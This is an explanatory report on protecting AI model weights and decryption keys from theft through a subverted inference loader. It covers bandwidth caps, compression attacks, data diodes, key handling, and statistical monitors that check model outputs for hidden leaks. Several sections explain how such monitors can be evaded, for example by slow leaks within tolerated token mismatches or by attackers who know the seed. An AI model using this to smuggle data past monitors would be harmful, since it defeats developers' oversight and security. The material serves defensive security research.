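Suppose every earlier check has failed, and the key service has released the weights key to a loader subverted to leak data. An insider may have planted a flaw in its source, or a tampered tool may have added code. The loader can read the weights, so any remaining protection has to come from equipment it doesn't control. A limit on outgoing data protects the weights well because they are so large, but it does almost nothing to protect the 32-byte key.

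### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the third of its increasingly strict sets of protections for more capable models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 new security controls, most of them standard practice elsewhere. The one it describes as experimental limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model's weights.

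Anthropic called these limits preliminary. They worked partly by detection, since unusual traffic could reveal an attempted theft, which security systems could then block. The company expected to lower the limits until even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to copy the weights out unnoticed. Introducing the limits had also forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems. It said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

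Neither the report nor Anthropic's shorter announcement gives a figure for the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. ASL-3 also excludes the attackers with the best chance of subverting a loader, namely state attackers who target the company specifically and insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic promised to improve the limits further, and one of its employees, Keri Warr, has since co-written several studies of how to tighten such limits and check what passes through them.

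### How long a terabyte takes

A subverted enclave would need about 12 days (10⁶ seconds) to send out a terabyte of weights at 1 megabyte per second, and about 3 years (10⁸ seconds) at 10 kilobytes per second.

A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model the effect with a formula equivalent to

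T = M / (C × R × f),

where T is the time needed, M the size of the weights, C the factor by which the thief compresses them, R the total rate of outgoing data and f the share of that data the thief can use. The table assumes the worst case, in which f is 1.

| Limit on outgoing data | 1 TB of weights | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times | A 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 17 hours | 3 hours | Under a thousandth of a second |
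| 10 kilobytes per second | 3 years | 72 days | 12 days | 3 thousandths of a second |
| 100 bytes per second | 317 years | 20 years | 3 years | A third of a second |

Unlike ordinary compression, compression for theft doesn't have to produce a model that runs quickly. Brown and colleagues compressed a model of 1.5 billion parameters about 16 times, then repaired it with further training on roughly 0.01% as much text as its developers had used. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. Random weights given the same training did no better than chance, so the knowledge had survived in the compressed copy.

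The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker because it comes mainly from how closely the compressed weights of larger models matched the originals, not from how well the repaired models worked. A developer should still plan for that much compression, because the larger models in these tests were easier to compress.

Compression also reduces the chance of catching the thief. If the developer has a 1% chance of detecting the theft each day, a theft that takes T days goes undetected with probability 0.99ᵀ. At 10 kilobytes per second, that probability is about 1 in 110,000 for the uncompressed terabyte, 48% after compressing it by a factor of 16, and 89% after compressing it by a factor of 100.

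Brown and colleagues also tested some defences and favoured a hidden watermark in the weights. The watermark requires few resources and can help the developer identify a stolen copy, but only after the theft.

The limit must cover the whole site, not each machine. A thousand servers, each limited to 10 kilobytes per second, can together send a terabyte in 28 hours.

### How much has to leave anyway

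An output limit can't be lower than the service's legitimate output. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text service receives ten pages a day, or 5,000 words. That is about 30 kilobytes per user per day, so a million users need roughly 350 kilobytes per second, and a limit of 10 kilobytes per second would serve only about 29,000 people. Images, speech and video need far more.

Compressing the answers before they leave would allow a lower limit. Both ends can run the same small language model to predict each next word, so that likelier words take fewer bits to send. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, improved on this by asking a model to shorten its answer and then compressing the shorter version, which came to about 3% of the original size. At that ratio, a limit of about 10 kilobytes per second would be enough for a million users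 of the text service, but they would get shorter answers.

The title refers to a more extreme method, in which a small model drafts an answer and sends a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave the protected site. This closed 23–72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones. However, the small model often improved nearly as much when it answered its own questions, so the stronger model's ten bits contributed less than those figures suggest, and brief rewrites look more useful for now.

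### Hardware limits and one-way links

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for hardware that physically limits the bandwidth out of each Weight Enclave, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices the attempted theft. Anthropic's 2025 bandwidth limits relied more on detection, which is a weakness when a thief sends data out within the normal volume of answers.

The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that must leave the enclave, and calls for other controls when this isn't true. It suggests discarding a model's reasoning text before sending its answers out, sending only combined results, and moving data-intensive systems into the enclave. The size of the cap is still undecided.

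Such a low cap is more realistic here than for a public chatbot because the surrounding network has no outside connection and serves only the developer's own work. But anything too large for the cap would have to be carried on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built sites divided into strictly separated parts, with formally verified protocols and data diodes between them. Data diodes are hardware links that carry data in only one direction. A diode pointing inward can deliver software or encrypted weights without giving a malicious loader a way to send data back. But users need answers, so some path must lead out. That path would need a rate limit as well as a diode, because a diode doesn't limit how much data leaves.

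RAND says developers could build these sites today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would not suit most services. Fixed software would give an attacker fewer chances to introduce a tainted update, but a loader that was already tainted would also stay in service longer.

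### Why the limit doesn't protect the key

A subverted enclave limited to sending one byte an hour could still leak a 32-byte key in 32 hours, and no useful service could run that slowly.

The thief also needs the encrypted weights, which may be much easier to get. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow developers to store them under weaker protection than the enclave, such as in ordinary cloud storage, because nobody should be able to read them without the key. Their threat model assumes that an attacker may control that storage. The host machine also relays the encrypted file whenever a loader starts, so a dishonest cloud operator could keep a copy. The three years in the table don't apply to a thief who has such a copy.

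Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who "harvest now, decrypt later", stealing encrypted data before they can read it. They describe attackers who later break the encryption or compromise the key service, but a subverted loader would let attackers decrypt the data equally well.

Two precautions in their design help less than they seem to. Many key services use envelope encryption, in which a master key stays inside the service and unlocks a second key that decrypts the data. The loader never sees the master key, but it receives the second key, which is the one a thief needs. RAND's requirement to generate the key inside the enclave removes the outside key service as a target, but if the enclave's own program is malicious, that program already has the key.

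### Making a leaked key less useful

The simplest remedy is to keep the encrypted weights behind the same bandwidth limit as the enclave, as if they were not encrypted. A thief with the key would still have to get the weights past the limit. Well-encrypted data can't usefully be compressed, so copying the encrypted file would take the full three years at 10 kilobytes per second. The thief could finish sooner only by having the loader compress the weights after decrypting them.

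This works where the developer controls the site, but not against a cloud company that hosts the enclave, since the company's machines handle the encrypted file. The rule also has to cover backups and the encrypted drives that the SL5 draft uses for large transfers.

**Keeping the key away from the loader.** The small, separate key-handling process suggested earlier would help here too. It should run only at start-up and exit before the enclave accepts any user's request. It still exchanges messages with the key service through the host, so those messages should have a fixed format with no room for extra data.

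Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design where the AI chip decrypts the weights itself and programs on the main processor only pass along encrypted data. Thiergart and colleagues similarly want keys kept in a dedicated part of the chip that the host can't read. They note that current products fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code checks still depend on an enclave on the main processor.

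A developer can split a key k into two random-looking parts, a and b, whose bitwise XOR is k (k = a ⊕ b). Neither part alone reveals anything about k, but some program has to recombine them, and that program can leak k.

If the developer encrypts the weights twice, with a different key for each layer, a single leaked key cannot decrypt the stored file. One program removes the outer layer and another removes the inner layer, so neither ever holds both keys. The half-decrypted data must stay inside the enclave. The developer should also build the two programs with different tools, because one tampered compiler could otherwise subvert both.

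Encrypting the weights in a thousand pieces, each with its own key, gives much less protection if the same loader receives every key. The keys would total 32 kilobytes, which a subverted loader could send out in about three seconds at 10 kilobytes per second.

**Changing the key.** Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one key for too many copies of a model. A developer could go further and encrypt a fresh copy with a new key each time a loader starts, then delete that copy once the weights are in memory. A leaked key would open only that copy. Neither this nor re-encryption after a leak protects copies already taken, so the developer still has to guard the encrypted file.

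They also suggest logging every use of the key service and, for especially dangerous models, keeping it offline except when a loader needs the key. This would stop an intruder from making requests at other times, but not a malicious loader that has been approved, since it receives the key during a planned start and leaves a normal log entry.

### Monitoring a program that nobody can inspect

The isolation that prevents a cloud operator from reading the weights also prevents the developer's investigators from inspecting the loader. Irregular presents inference that is "completely invisible to the outside world" as a benefit of the technology, which it is if the program has not been subverted.

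Investigators can run the loader in an enclave's debug mode, but only with harmless substitute weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the real weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside an enclave too. A malicious loader could also detect debug mode and behave properly while it is on.

Network monitoring has a similar problem. If users' messages stay encrypted until they reach the enclave, a network monitor can measure only the amount and timing of traffic. If the encryption ends at the cloud company's servers, the company can inspect the answers, but users lose their privacy from the company. The developer could instead run a checking program in a separate enclave, where it could read answers without revealing them to anyone. The developer would have to build that program as carefully as the loader.

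### Checking answers against a trusted copy

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a random number chosen from a starting value, the seed, determines which one it picks. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore repeat the calculation and should get nearly the same answer. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use this to limit how much a compromised server can leak through its answers:

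1. A server outside the attacker's control logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated verification server secretly picks a random sample and repeats the calculations with a trusted copy of the model and software.
3. It estimates how likely each token was to come from an honest run, and flags those that are too unlikely.
4. Security staff investigate when the differences exceed a set threshold.

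Checking the answers takes less compute than producing them did, because the verification server already has the full text and can process all its tokens at once. The server can't require an exact match, because GPUs may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding and occasionally the chosen token. A subverted enclave could therefore still leak some data through the differences that the check tolerates.

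On a model of 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues reduced the room for hidden data to under 0.5% of the output, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the same percentage held under an output limit of 10 kilobytes per second, a thief could use only 50 bytes per second. Stealing the model would then take more than 600 years, or about six years if it were compressed to a hundredth of its size.

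These figures depend on demanding assumptions. The attacker must be unable to tamper with the logs, predict which answers will be checked, or signal in other ways, such as by the timing of replies. The verification server must be honest, so the developer should build its software with different tools from the loader's. The verification server also holds the weights, so it needs at least as much protection as the servers it checks.

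The mathematics shows why this protects large secrets better than small ones. Suppose the check permits τ bits of unexplained variation per token and the attacker sends ℓ tokens. Rinberg and colleagues prove that the attacker's chance of conveying an n-bit secret exceeds that of a random guess by at most

(2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2ⁿ.

The chance stays negligible for a terabyte (n = 8 × 10¹²) until the attacker has sent a very large amount of text, but n is only 256 for the key, so the formula no longer rules out a leak once ℓτ reaches 256.

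A patient thief may leave too little evidence in any single answer, so Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine evidence across many. Honest servers produced at least one mismatched token in 41–87% of answers, depending on the model, so mismatches alone mean little. Their monitor concentrates on mismatches that rounding is unlikely to explain. It first measures how often these occur on a trusted server, giving an upper estimate q. After each new answer, it multiplies its running total of evidence by

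1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if not, and λ controls how strongly the answer counts. Evidence builds up only if suspicious answers keep arriving more often than they should. The monitor raises an alarm at 200, a threshold that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1% or less, however long it runs. This guarantee holds only while the prompts and the serving software resemble those used to measure q, so a developer has to recalibrate after changing either.

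In simulations on four models, the monitor caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An alarm based on the 2025 paper's classification of individual tokens missed all of these attacks and went off on every honest stream. However, that paper had let developers decide how to combine results over time.

Attackers who knew the seed and leaked slowly were harder to catch. On one model, the monitor always detected a leak of about 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers. On another, where honest mismatches were more common, it never detected a leak of about 0.03 bits per token in the same number of answers. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take more than 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,400, or roughly 30 answers of the average length in the test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge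 that slow leaks can still carry "small secrets", so a developer who relies on output checking should keep the key out of the program that writes the answers.
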